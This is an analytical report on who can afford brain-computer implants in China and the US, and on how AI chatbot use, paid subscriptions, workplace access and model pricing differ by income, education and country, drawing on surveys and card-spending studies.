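Chinese regulators approved NEO on 13 March 2026, and the national insurance authority soon gave it a billing code, but each province decides whether to pay for it. According to 丁, Beijing reimburses the full implantation fee, and the city of Ningbo reimburses the rest after the patient pays the first 10%. This helps patients very little, because the fee is less than 2% of the combined cost of the device and the procedure.

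In Shanghai, where the first operation took place, public insurance doesn't pay for the device. A notice from the city's insurance bureau, 上海市医疗保障局's *关于新增本市部分医保医用耗材目录的通知* (2026), added BCI implants and their components to the city's list of medical materials on 24 March 2026 but marked both "not paid". An earlier notice, 上海市医疗保障局's *关于本市试行脑机接口相关医疗服务价格项目的通知* (2025), also excluded the procedure fees from basic insurance for the time being.

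Yet both 张 and 丁 report that patients pay somewhat over 300,000 yuan after Shanghai's medical insurance contributes. They probably mean Huhuibao, a city-backed commercial policy that residents can buy to supplement public insurance. It covers up to 150,000 yuan of BCI materials, according to 虎嗅网's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026). 中财网's *脑机接口临床提速+收费落地 美好医疗切入核心供应链* (2026), a summary of stockbrokers' research, puts the payout at 30%. For a 400,000-yuan system, the policy would then pay 120,000 yuan and the patient 280,000 plus any deductible.

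It is not publicly known who paid for the first operation. If the patient had Huhuibao and was charged the usual price, they probably paid about three quarters of it themselves. But Neuracle or the hospital could have covered some of the cost because the operation was a showcase. Two days after the operation was announced, the Huhuibao deductible and payout rate were still unclear.

Most Chinese families could not afford 300,000 yuan. China's National Bureau of Statistics put average disposable income in 2024 at 41,314 yuan per person, so the patient's share equals about seven years' income. For someone in the richest fifth of households it is about three years' income, and for someone in the poorest fifth, about 31. Relatives can pool their savings, but a severe spinal injury tends to reduce what a family earns.

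The state-owned insurer PICC has offered a different kind of policy. *China's Invasive Brain Chip Surgery Get Insurance Coverage for First Time* (Deng, August 2026) describes its accident cover for BCI operations at one hospital in Zhejiang province. The policy compensates for harm from the operation but doesn't pay for the implant. Deng, a professor of healthcare law, stresses that PICC tailored it to particular hospitals, procedures and devices. A standard product would need much more data on complications and on how long the devices last.

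Access also depends on medical eligibility, not just price. Participants in NEO's trial had to be 18 to 65, with a neck-level spinal injury, some remaining shoulder and arm movement, and normal cognition. Only some of the more than 3.7 million people in China with spinal cord injuries would qualify. At a BCI clinic in Beijing that recruits for a trial of another implant, the 30 weekly appointments are nearly always full, but only about 10% of those who come reach a detailed assessment. Many patients travel there from other provinces, which is easier for people with money.

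### Later approvals in China

On 20 October 2026 China approved a second device that its developers call a brain-computer interface. *中国首个植入式听觉神经接口产品正式获批* (王, 2026) describes an auditory brainstem implant for children who can't use a cochlear implant because they were born with a badly malformed inner ear or without a hearing nerve. It sends sound signals straight to the brainstem through 16 electrodes to restore hearing, and doesn't decode a person's intentions. The device is new to Chinese manufacturing, but the FDA approved an implant of this kind in 2000.

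The next Chinese implant approved to decode movement may be Beinao No. 1, developed by a Beijing research institute and its partner company. Surgeons had implanted it in more than 40 people by September 2026, and the developers plan to apply for approval in early 2027, according to 北京日报's *北脑一号”最新进展披露* (2026). A second approved product would give hospitals and insurers some bargaining power over the price of NEO.

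### American trials and the route to Medicare

In September 2026, no implantable brain-computer interface was on general sale in the United States, and Medicare did not cover one, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience were all testing devices in patients. In 2025, the FDA had cleared Precision's thin electrode film for up to 30 days' use, long enough for surgeons to map a patient's brain but too short for home use.

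Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that in late November the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, which the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is the large study a company uses to seek approval. More than 30 people had received Neuralink's implant in earlier studies. The FDA's decision permits only the trial, and Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or how long it will run.

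A sale date before 2029 looks optimistic. If recruiting and following patients takes two years, and FDA review takes the 12 to 18 months that the Commission gives for a new high-risk implant, approval would come in late 2029 or 2030. The Commission also warns that new neurological treatments take 11.1 years on average to reach approval, but that figure comes from a report on drug development and is a poor guide to devices.

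Medicare would then decide whether to cover the device. In April 2026 the FDA and CMS announced a programme called RAPID (Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device). It brings CMS experts into discussions with a manufacturer early in the FDA's review, so that one trial can provide the evidence both agencies need. The Commission estimates that RAPID could shorten the wait between approval and national coverage from about a year to as little as two months.

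RAPID applies to certain devices that the FDA has designated as breakthroughs. In September it was still unclear whether these would include brain implants, according to Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*. Faster coverage would also not fix a payment rate that was too low for hospitals, the problem that has limited cochlear implants under Medicaid.

Medicare coverage could still make access much more equal. Most people paralysed before 65 can join Medicare after two years on disability benefits, and people with ALS can join without that wait. Poorer patients would therefore have public insurance from the beginning, although they would need Medicaid or another policy to cover the 20% of costs that Medicare usually leaves to patients. American insurers already pay for NeuroPace's brain implant, which detects the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain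 to stop it. The company's revenue was about $100 million in 2025.

### What an implant costs over a lifetime

Neuralink's implant has no price yet, and trial participants pay nothing (Hale, 2026, *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?*). The published figures are company targets. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Neuralink expected each operation to cost it about $10,500, including examinations, parts and labour, and planned to charge insurers about $40,000. In 2025 Bloomberg reported a newer plan for 20,000 operations a year and $1 billion in revenue by 2031, which works out to $50,000 per operation. Neither figure shows what a hospital would charge or what patients would need in later years.

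| Component | What is known | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device | About 400,000 yuan for NEO | Whether competition will lower the price |
| Surgery | At most 6,552 yuan for implantation in Hubei | Scans, hospital stay and American surgical fees |
| Calibration and training | Six hours a day for at least a month in NEO's trial | Who pays the therapists and engineers |
| Replacement | At most 3,139 yuan for removal in Hubei, plus a new device and operation | How many years an implant lasts |
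| Support | Check-ups, software updates and spare external parts | Whether the company will still exist |

These add up to

lifetime cost = n(D + S) + (n − 1)R + C + T·U

where n is the number of implants a person needs, D is the price of each device, S is the surgery, R is the removal of an old implant, C is calibration and training, T is the number of years of use and U is the yearly cost of support.

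A 35-year-old who wants to use NEO for 30 years would need three implants if each lasts ten years. At today's device price and Hubei's fees, the devices and operations would cost about 1.2 million yuan. If each implant lasts five years, the total is about 2.5 million. Both totals leave out C and U, which have no published price. Training takes six hours a day for 30 days, or 180 hours, much of it with staff present.

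Nobody yet knows how long NEO will last. The Commission reports that many BCI implants fail after their first year, often because the signal degrades or a battery or mechanical part gives out. NEO has no internal battery, which removes one cause of failure. Two years after receiving the implant, the trial's first recipient in Shanghai was still training with it at home for about an hour and a half a day.

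The device makes up nearly all of the Chinese total, so a discount on it would lower the total by nearly the same proportion. If a national bulk purchase cut the price of NEO by three quarters, as one did for cochlear implants, the system would cost 100,000 yuan, which is still more than two years of average income. In the United States, surgery and hospital care are much more expensive, so the same discount on the device would lower the total by a smaller proportion.

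### When the manufacturer leaves

Second Sight, a Californian company, made an artificial retina called Argus II for people blinded by an inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor, which passed them to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes of light that helped them find doorways, kerbs or the lines of a crossing. The FDA approved the device in 2013, and it cost about $150,000, excluding surgery and training. Medicare paid for some patients, and more than 350 people worldwide received one.

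In 2019 the company stopped making Argus II to concentrate on a brain implant. It ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. The journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described the consequences in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. One woman was changing trains on the New York subway when her implant stopped working for good. Another user needed a brain scan, but his doctors couldn't find out from the company whether the scan was safe with his implant. People whose glasses or processors broke had to hunt for spares. Removing the implant required another operation, so some users kept implants in their eyes that no longer worked.

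Insurance had paid for these patients' devices but had not guaranteed years of repairs. A rich user in the same position might pay to have the device removed and replaced with a rival product, but a poorer one would probably have to go without a replacement.

NEO's users also depend on Neuracle, which lost 230 million yuan in 2025. Its revenue of 108 million yuan came from non-implanted equipment. The company has applied to list on the Shanghai stock exchange under rules for companies not yet profitable, and could be forced off the exchange if its results are still poor four years later. Delisting would make it harder to raise money for repairs and updates, though it would not shut the company down.

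### Two routes to healthy users

Implants could reach healthy people through medicine. Insurers would first pay for patients' implants, surgeons would gain experience, and larger sales would spread the cost of research over more devices. American doctors can already legally use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't approved, so a healthy buyer would need only a willing surgeon and the money.

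But medical coverage would lower the price of the device much more than the price of the operation. Even if Neuralink met its targets, a healthy American would still pay tens of thousands of dollars. The surgery is also risky. In deep brain stimulation, roughly 1 to 2% of patients have bleeding in the brain. Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept that risk, but few healthy people would accept it to control a computer slightly faster. If an implant clearly improved memory or reasoning, more healthy people would want one, and the first users would be rich.

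Other devices need no surgery. Headbands that record electrical activity through the scalp already cost a few hundred dollars, and people use them for meditation, sleep tracking and fatigue warnings. The skull blurs the signals, so these devices can't match an implant's speed or precision. Ultrasound, which the OpenAI-backed company Merge Labs is pursuing, can track blood flow in the brain in more detail. But blood flow changes more slowly than electrical signals, so ultrasound is poorly suited to fast tasks such as decoding speech.

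People in the industry disagree about the timing. One Chinese founder told 丁 that a light headset for controlling robots or holding a "thought conversation" with an AI agent could arrive within five years. Zhang Lei, who runs the company behind Beinao No. 1, expects BCIs to remain mainly medical for five to ten years. Zhang's forecast is easier to believe, since the headset would need much better signal quality than anyone has demonstrated.

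The evidence that non-surgical stimulation improves thinking is somewhat better than the evidence that implants do. Grover and colleagues (2022) applied weak alternating currents to the scalps of older adults for 20 minutes a day on four days, and found that they recalled word lists better a month later. The equipment could be cheap to make. But other studies of electrical stimulation have given inconsistent results, and remembering more words from a list is very different from doing a job better.

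Non-surgical devices can also read electrical signals from muscles instead of the brain. Meta sells a wristband that does this, together with a pair of smart glasses, for $799. In a 2025 study by Meta's researchers, people used such a wristband to write at 20.9 words per minute by moving their fingers as if they held a pen. For a healthy person, the wristband is already a cheaper and safer way to control a computer than an implant, although most people can type faster.

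## Who uses AI now, and who pays for it?

AI assistants have spread much further than brain implants. Roughly half of American adults were using an AI chatbot in February 2026, through a free version, a paid subscription, or a tool their employer supplied. Richer Americans are about 1.6 times as likely as poorer Americans to use a chatbot at all, about twice as likely to pay for one, and about four times as likely to use AI at work.

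### Any use

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Overall, 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, with rates of 41% among lower-income adults, 49% among middle-income adults and 66% among upper-income adults. Pew defines middle income as two thirds of the median to double the median, after adjusting for family size and local prices.

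Chatbot use varies more by age than by income. Two thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 or over, while the gap between lower and upper incomes was 25 percentage points. The income gap doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the lower-income group includes many students, who tend to use AI, and many retired people, who tend not to.

This gap is small compared with that of the early internet. In 2001, when a little over half of Americans were online, the gap between the poorest and richest families was 54 points. Part of the difference between the two gaps comes from the choice of income groups. The poorest families in 2001 had incomes under $15,000, while Pew's lower-income group today covers more than a quarter of adults, many of whom are not very poor.

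Price is unlikely to keep many people from trying a chatbot, because the main ones have free versions. Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and cost wasn't one of them. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third called not knowing how to use a chatbot a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

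In the lower-income group, 20% had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% in the upper-income group. Among people who had heard of them, about 51% of lower-income adults and 69% of upper-income adults used them. Lack of awareness therefore accounts for roughly 7 points of the 25-point gap in use between the groups. Lower-income adults were also more pessimistic about how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. Among them, 17% expected a good effect and 32% a bad one, compared with 34% and 24% of upper-income adults.

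*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records of what American households did on their home computers rather than surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. By the end of 2023, 7.1% of low-income households and 12.0% of high-income ones had visited ChatGPT at least once. A year later, the figures were 13.3% and 20.3%.

The gap in AI use between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, which Blank and his colleagues describe as a growing divide. Over the same period, the ratio between the two groups' rates fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Low-income households reached a rate of 13.3% within a year of high-income households passing it. The records leave out phones, which poorer people rely on more, so they probably exaggerate the gap. They also leave out households without a computer, and that omission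 could make the gap look smaller than it is.

Blank and his colleagues also measured the share of browsing time each household had spent in 2021 on sites whose tasks a chatbot can mostly do, such as Wikipedia and homework sites. In the third of households with the highest share, 20% had tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, compared with 12% in the lowest third. But these habits explain little of the income gap in ChatGPT use, because high-income households had spent 11.2% of their browsing time on such sites and low-income households 10.0%.

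### Different assistants for different incomes

The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 on which AI services they had used in the past week. Half of American adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, and 24% live in households with incomes below $50,000. If income made no difference, each service's users would have the same income split.

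| Weekly users of | From households on $100,000 or more | From households under $50,000 | Richer group's rate of use divided by poorer group's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 80% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 15% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Grok | 56% | 22% | 1.2 |
| Meta AI | 37% | 32% | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, richer households contain 50% of adults but 60% of ChatGPT's users, so their rate of use is 1.2 times the average. Poorer households contain 24% of adults but 17% of users, so their rate is about 0.7 times the average. Dividing the richer households' rate by the poorer households' rate gives 1.7.

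Poorer Americans are nearly twice as likely as richer ones to use Meta AI, probably because Meta puts it inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where people come across it without looking for an AI service. Claude is popular with programmers and other well-paid professionals, but the comparison between income groups is imprecise for Claude because only about 13 of its 201 users in the survey came from households under $50,000.

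Claude also had a small audience at the time. According to The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier*, 6% of adults in households with incomes of $100,000 or more used it in a given week, while 37% used ChatGPT. The ratios in the table imply that about 1% of adults in households under $50,000 used Claude and 22% used ChatGPT. The gap between the two income groups is therefore about 15 percentage points for ChatGPT and 5 for Claude, although Claude's users are much richer on average.

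In the same survey, 44% of the high earners had used no AI that week. Most of them could easily afford a subscription, so many people evidently go without AI for reasons other than money.

### Comparing AI with the early internet

Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compares AI use in each European country in 2025 with internet use there in the year when about the same share of people were online as now use AI. Today's internet users are a poor comparison for a technology that reached the public in late 2022, because nearly everyone in Europe is now online.

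The data come from official surveys of Europeans aged 16 to 74, which ask about use in the past three months. Watanabe compares people with a university degree or similar qualification with people who have at most finished lower secondary school. In Spain, 38% of people used generative AI in 2025, including 51% of the more educated group and 20% of the less educated one. Internet use was closest to that level in 2003, when 37% of Spaniards were online, including 71% of the more educated group and 15% of the less educated one. The gap between the groups was about 30 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet.

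Watanabe could match 16 of the 35 countries this way, using internet data from 2003 to 2010. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet, and AI had the smaller gap in 15 of the 16 countries. The ratio between the groups was also usually smaller for AI, with a median of about 2.8, compared with 3.9 for the internet.

The result for ratios is less reliable. AI had the smaller ratio in 13 of the 16 countries. For five countries, the year Watanabe matched was the first with internet data, and without them the count is 9 of 11. Chance could produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5% of the time. Ratios are also unstable when very few people in the less educated group use a technology, as in Romania, where only 1.7% of that group was online in 2006.

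The size of the difference in percentage points depends on how the comparison adjusts for education. Europe has many more graduates now than in the mid-2000s, and graduates use both technologies more, so the national average rises even if nobody's habits change. A national average of 38% can therefore reflect an earlier stage of adoption today than in 2005, and gaps in percentage points tend to be smaller at an early stage.

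To try to account for the change in education, Watanabe recalculated the old internet averages using today's mix of education levels and, separately, matched years by use among people with a medium level of education. The typical gap was then about 10 to 11 points smaller for AI than for the internet, instead of 28. These checks covered seven and eight countries, and not the same ones, so they don't show how much of the original difference comes from the change in education.

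Teenagers could also distort the comparison, because a 17-year-old still at school counts as having little education. In Czechia, 47% of people with little education used AI, compared with 35% of all Czechs. But students were heavy users of the early internet too. When Watanabe looked only at people aged 25 to 54, the education gap in percentage points was still smaller for AI than for the early internet in all 12 countries with suitable data, typically by about 22 points.

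AI could have a smaller gap than the internet did because it needs less new equipment. Getting online in 2005 usually took a computer and a monthly connection, while anyone with a smartphone can now open a free assistant. But low cost alone doesn't guarantee a small gap. Internet banking also cost little for people who were already online, yet its education gap was about as large in percentage points as the internet's had been at the same level of use. Measured as a ratio, the banking gap was larger in 12 of 15 countries.

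The 16 countries are mostly in southern and eastern Europe. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden are missing because their earliest usable internet figures were already well above their AI use in 2025. Before doing the analysis, Watanabe had seen some of the figures and expected a smaller gap, and nobody outside can check the analysis plan. The study measures education, not income, and many recent graduates earn little. Still, its result is in the same direction as the rough American comparison between income groups.

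### Who pays for a subscription

Far fewer people pay for AI than use it. *Who Pays for AI?*, a study by economists at Warwick, the London School of Economics and Imperial, identified British subscribers from anonymised bank and card transactions. According to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*, about one in 20 UK adults now pays for a personal subscription, and the number of subscribers has roughly doubled each year. The top fifth of earners are almost twice as likely to pay as the bottom fifth.

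Early subscribers earned 70% more than the average worker, and recent ones earn 30% more. This suggests that subscriptions are growing faster, in percentage terms, among lower earners. If low earners were following the same curve as high earners a few years later, the mix of new subscribers would hardly have changed yet, because both groups would grow by nearly the same percentage each year while use is far below its ceiling. A few very highly paid people among the first customers could account for some of the fall, because they would raise the early average a lot.

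The kind of work people do seems to matter more than their pay in whether they subscribe to AI. The University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026) reports that 16% of people in office-based roles such as academic and IT work subscribe, compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives. The office-based group is therefore more than six times as likely to subscribe, while the top fifth of earners are less than twice as likely as the bottom fifth.

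Studies in the United States find fewer subscribers but similar income gaps. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card records for 174 million consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the four big providers in the data. People earning more than $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

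Bank data suggest that few American households pay for AI. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that about 3% of Bank of America's customer households did. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports a share of about 2% for American households, based on PNC Bank data. By comparison, about 25% of consumers paid for streaming and 5% of households spent money on sports-betting apps. Many households that could afford $20 a month for AI evidently prefer to spend it on something else.

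These monthly figures understate how many people have ever paid. Egan and his colleagues found that 20 to 45% of a provider's customers were still subscribing a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. In PNC's data, the average subscription lasted seven months.

Only 3% of households pay for AI. Bowley and Wadford suggest that paid AI is spreading to the middle class, partly because median spending on AI grew fastest among households earning $75,000 to $125,000 in February 2026. That growth is weak evidence because the median must cover only households that already pay, so it can rise without any new subscribers. The number of paying households is a better measure, and it had risen 38% above its 2024 average, but that figure isn't broken down by income.

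### Is the gap in paid use widening?

Consumer Edge, a company that analyses American card payments, reports that the gap between income groups is widening. It published the richest group's share and yearly growth, and the gap between the richest and poorest groups in both years. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Share of cardholders paying for AI | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
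| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of $150,000 or more | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Income under $40,000 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Point gap | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Ratio gap | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Whether the gap widened depends on the measure, as it did with internet use around 2000. Both groups' shares roughly doubled, so the gap in percentage points nearly doubled too. But the poorest group's share grew slightly faster, so the ratio between the two shares fell from 2.3 to 2.1. Because the published figures are rounded, the ratio may hardly have changed.

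In early 2026, the poorest cardholders were paying for AI at about the same rate as the richest had a year earlier. This one-year lag is short, but the smartphone lag among poor Americans was also short at first and later grew. Even in the richest group, 95% were not yet paying, so these figures are almost no help in predicting where use will level off.

Income makes little difference across the middle of the range. Cardholders earning from $40,000 to $100,000 had nearly the same rates, and every group below $150,000 had a rate between about 2.4% and 3.7%. The richest group stands apart because its rate rose by 2.5 percentage points in a year, while the others rose by one to two.

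Much of the income gap in paying for AI exists because richer people are more likely to use it at all. About 8% of richer chatbot users pay (if 5% of richer people pay and 66% use chatbots), compared with about 6% of poorer users (if 2.4% pay and 41% use them). These are rough estimates because the two sources use different income bands, but they suggest that income makes a modest difference to whether a user pays. The income gradient was steeper for Wegovy in Denmark, where users paid far more than the roughly $20 a month that a typical AI subscription costs.

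Card records miss people who have no card, and a student whose parents pay for a subscription appears in them as a richer, older customer. More importantly, neither the British study nor the American card studies include subscriptions that employers buy for their staff.

### Richer and poorer countries

AI use varies a lot even within Europe. In the official figures that Watanabe used, 17% of people in Turkey and 18% in Romania had used generative AI during a three-month period in 2025, compared with 47% in Estonia. National income predicts use only loosely, since more people used it in Greece (44%) than in Austria (39%), which is much richer.

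In poorer countries, most of the economic benefit of AI so far goes to a small group. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used data on AI use to estimate how concentrated its value is within each country. Their index is close to 1.0 in developing economies, which means a small set of professionals accounts for almost all the value. In high-income countries it averages 0.4 to 0.5 and is falling in many of them. Concentration is related to national income and to how ready a country's regulation is for AI. Use also broadens more slowly in countries where English isn't an official language.

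The index measures value, not the number of users, so it can be close to 1.0 in a country where many people occasionally ask a free chatbot a question. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern with other recent technologies, which reached poorer countries quickly but were used lightly there.

Ways of getting AI without a personal subscription don't necessarily help poorer people. Caribou's *Is compute the new airtime* describes two. One is to download an open model and run it privately, which is inexpensive and flexible but takes good hardware and technical skill. The other is to work for an organisation that pays for AI, such as a large company or a government. Such formal jobs are scarcer in poor countries, where many people work for themselves or in small family businesses.

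### AI at work

In the United States, AI use rises with income much more steeply at work than at home. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked employed Americans whether they had used AI in their current job during the past year, and 39% said they had. The share rose from 15.9% of those earning under $50,000 to 66.3% of those earning over $200,000, according to *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog. Use was also more common among college graduates (59%) than other workers (23%), and among full-time workers (43%) than part-time workers (25%).

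A second official survey found less use but a similar pattern. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* reports that one in four workers surveyed in October 2025 used generative AI on the job. Workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use it as those with only a high school diploma, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Much of this gap probably reflects the jobs themselves. Many low-paid workers, such as hotel cleaners, have less use for a chatbot during their shift than a lawyer who drafts letters. Employers' decisions matter too. In the New York survey, 37% of workers said that their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said that their employer banned them. The published results don't break down these answers by income, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain if every employer offered AI.

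More people seem to get AI through their employer than buy it themselves. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who had recently used AI for work, a third used a service that their employer paid for or provided, and another 11% combined one with a personal account. Half relied on their own subscription or used AI without one. In a July survey by Epoch AI, 469 of 1,103 workers had used AI at least partly for work in the past week. Together, the surveys imply that nearly a fifth of American workers use AI from their employer. By comparison, about 3% of consumers pay the big providers themselves. The comparison is rough because some of the employer tools may come free with other software.

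If employer subscriptions go mainly to better-paid staff, as the New York figures suggest, card data understate the advantage of high earners. An engineer with a company account has no reason to buy the same service privately, and so appears in card records as a non-subscriber. A freelance translator or an unemployed person has to pay or use a free version.

People whose employer pays for their AI subscription use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 38% of employed users on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer provided one. The subscription may lead people to use AI more at work, but employers may also buy it for the staff who need it most.

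Training is even less common than the tools. Only 15.9% of workers in the New York survey said their employer offered AI training, while 38% considered it important. The bank asked workers without training how much of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered it. The average answer was 11.4%, but 61% of them would give up nothing. Workers whose employer already offered training would want 24.2% more pay, on average, to take a job without it. The difference may arise because people tend to value a benefit more once they have it, or because training is worth more in the jobs that offer it.

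In a survey, workers without a college degree said they would give up more of their salary for training than graduates would, but they are less likely to have an employer that offers it. These answers are hypothetical, and few people would really accept an 11% pay cut for a training course. Even so, the answers suggest that lack of interest isn't the only reason less educated workers use AI less in their jobs.

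## Is AI getting cheaper for people who want the best models?

In 2024 and 2025, the price of using AI for a given task fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. Over the same period, the best models became more expensive to run because they did far more computing for each answer. People can therefore expect to pay much less for last year's abilities, but they may pay more if they always want the newest models.

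### How companies charge for AI

AI companies measure use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Businesses and software developers usually pay by the token, and tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the Chinese company Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5.

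At Kimi's prices, a 500-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs about one cent. An agent working on a large software project might read 20 million tokens and write one million, partly because it rereads its earlier work at each step. That job would cost $50 with Kimi and $100 with Opus 5.5, before discounts for rereading stored text.

Most people never see these prices. Some pay a flat monthly fee to use the service up to a limit, so light users help pay for heavy ones. Others use free plans, which advertisers, subscribers and investors pay for.

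### What the free plan leaves out

ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, has six plans for individuals in the United States. The prices come from OpenAI's help pages, except the price of Go, which comes from Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | Unlimited everyday text chats, with limited use of files, images and data analysis |
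| Go | $8 | The same chats, with higher limits on files, images and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | More models, more control over reasoning and higher limits |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Pro models and more use |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More use than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The most use, and "Ultrafast" versions of two leading models |

Other companies have used a similar range of prices. In 2025 Anthropic charged $20 a month for its basic Claude subscription and $100 or $200 for heavier use, and Google's plans cost about $20 and $250.

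The free version of ChatGPT includes web search, image creation and analysis of the user's own data, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* also lists limited access to deep research, which produces long reports, and to Codex, which writes software. Some users see advertisements. When OpenAI introduced the Go plan, it intended to test advertisements on its two cheapest plans in the US and keep them off the others.

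In the summer of 2026, the main difference between ChatGPT plans was the model. Free and Go users had GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* describes as the smallest in its family, while the larger Terra and Sol were available only on higher plans or by paying per token. Free users could ask the model to think for longer, but only subscribers could choose how long. In October, OpenAI gave all users access to GPT-6, its flagship system, according to Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026). GPT-6 comes in several versions, so free users don't necessarily get the strongest one.

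In August OpenAI also removed the limit on free users' text conversations, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* reports. This runs against Asia Times's (2026) argument in April that AI companies were breaking their early promise of generous free plans.

Heavy users have had the opposite experience. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, OpenAI announced at the end of September that it would halve the use included in Pro 200. It kept the plan's price the same and introduced the $500 plan on the same day. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the lower allowance to "increasingly efficient models". Customers would be no worse off if a typical job now uses half as much as it did before, but OpenAI has published no figures that would let them check this.

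OpenAI tightened limits again in November, after finding that it had been undercounting use since the launch of GPT-6.2. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reports that paying users could now reach their limits up to 40% faster. At worst, the same subscription then buys 29% less work. OpenAI was also testing a single allowance for chats and Work, its tool for longer tasks. Free Press Journal, in *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*, expected the shared allowance to reach Plus, Pro and Business customers in December.

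Faster versions also cost more. The Ultrafast versions in Pro 500 use up the allowance at eight times the standard rate. Once the allowance runs out, customers can buy credits, which Ultrafast uses at six times the standard rate.

### The price of a given ability

Subscription prices are a poor measure of what a given level of performance costs, because both the models and the usage limits keep changing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured that cost directly in *The Price of Progress*. They used archived web pages to find the cheapest supplier's token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used to complete a standard test. The token count matters because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes thousands of them before answering.

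For each test, they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here the price is the cost of running the whole test, t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's right answers to its wrong ones. Because the equation includes the score, β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models of the same ability. If β₂ is −1.6, the price falls by a factor of about five each year.

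The main results leave out models that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would ignore them.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes no fall in price. Across all models, including poor-value ones, the three yearly falls were only 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. A customer who stays with a familiar product may therefore miss much of the saving.

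Prices fell fastest for the most capable models. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. The 5-to-10-fold range is a better guide because the earlier analysis compared prices per token, which doesn't account for the growing number of tokens that newer models use.

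### The price of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose by 3 to 18 times a year. The two trends are compatible. In their example, computing for AI becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They warn that if the cost of running record-holding models keeps rising, access to the best models could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

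The rise is much less certain than the fall. Few models ever hold a record, so the study has only five to seven record-holders per test, and a single model that reasons at great length can change the trend a lot.

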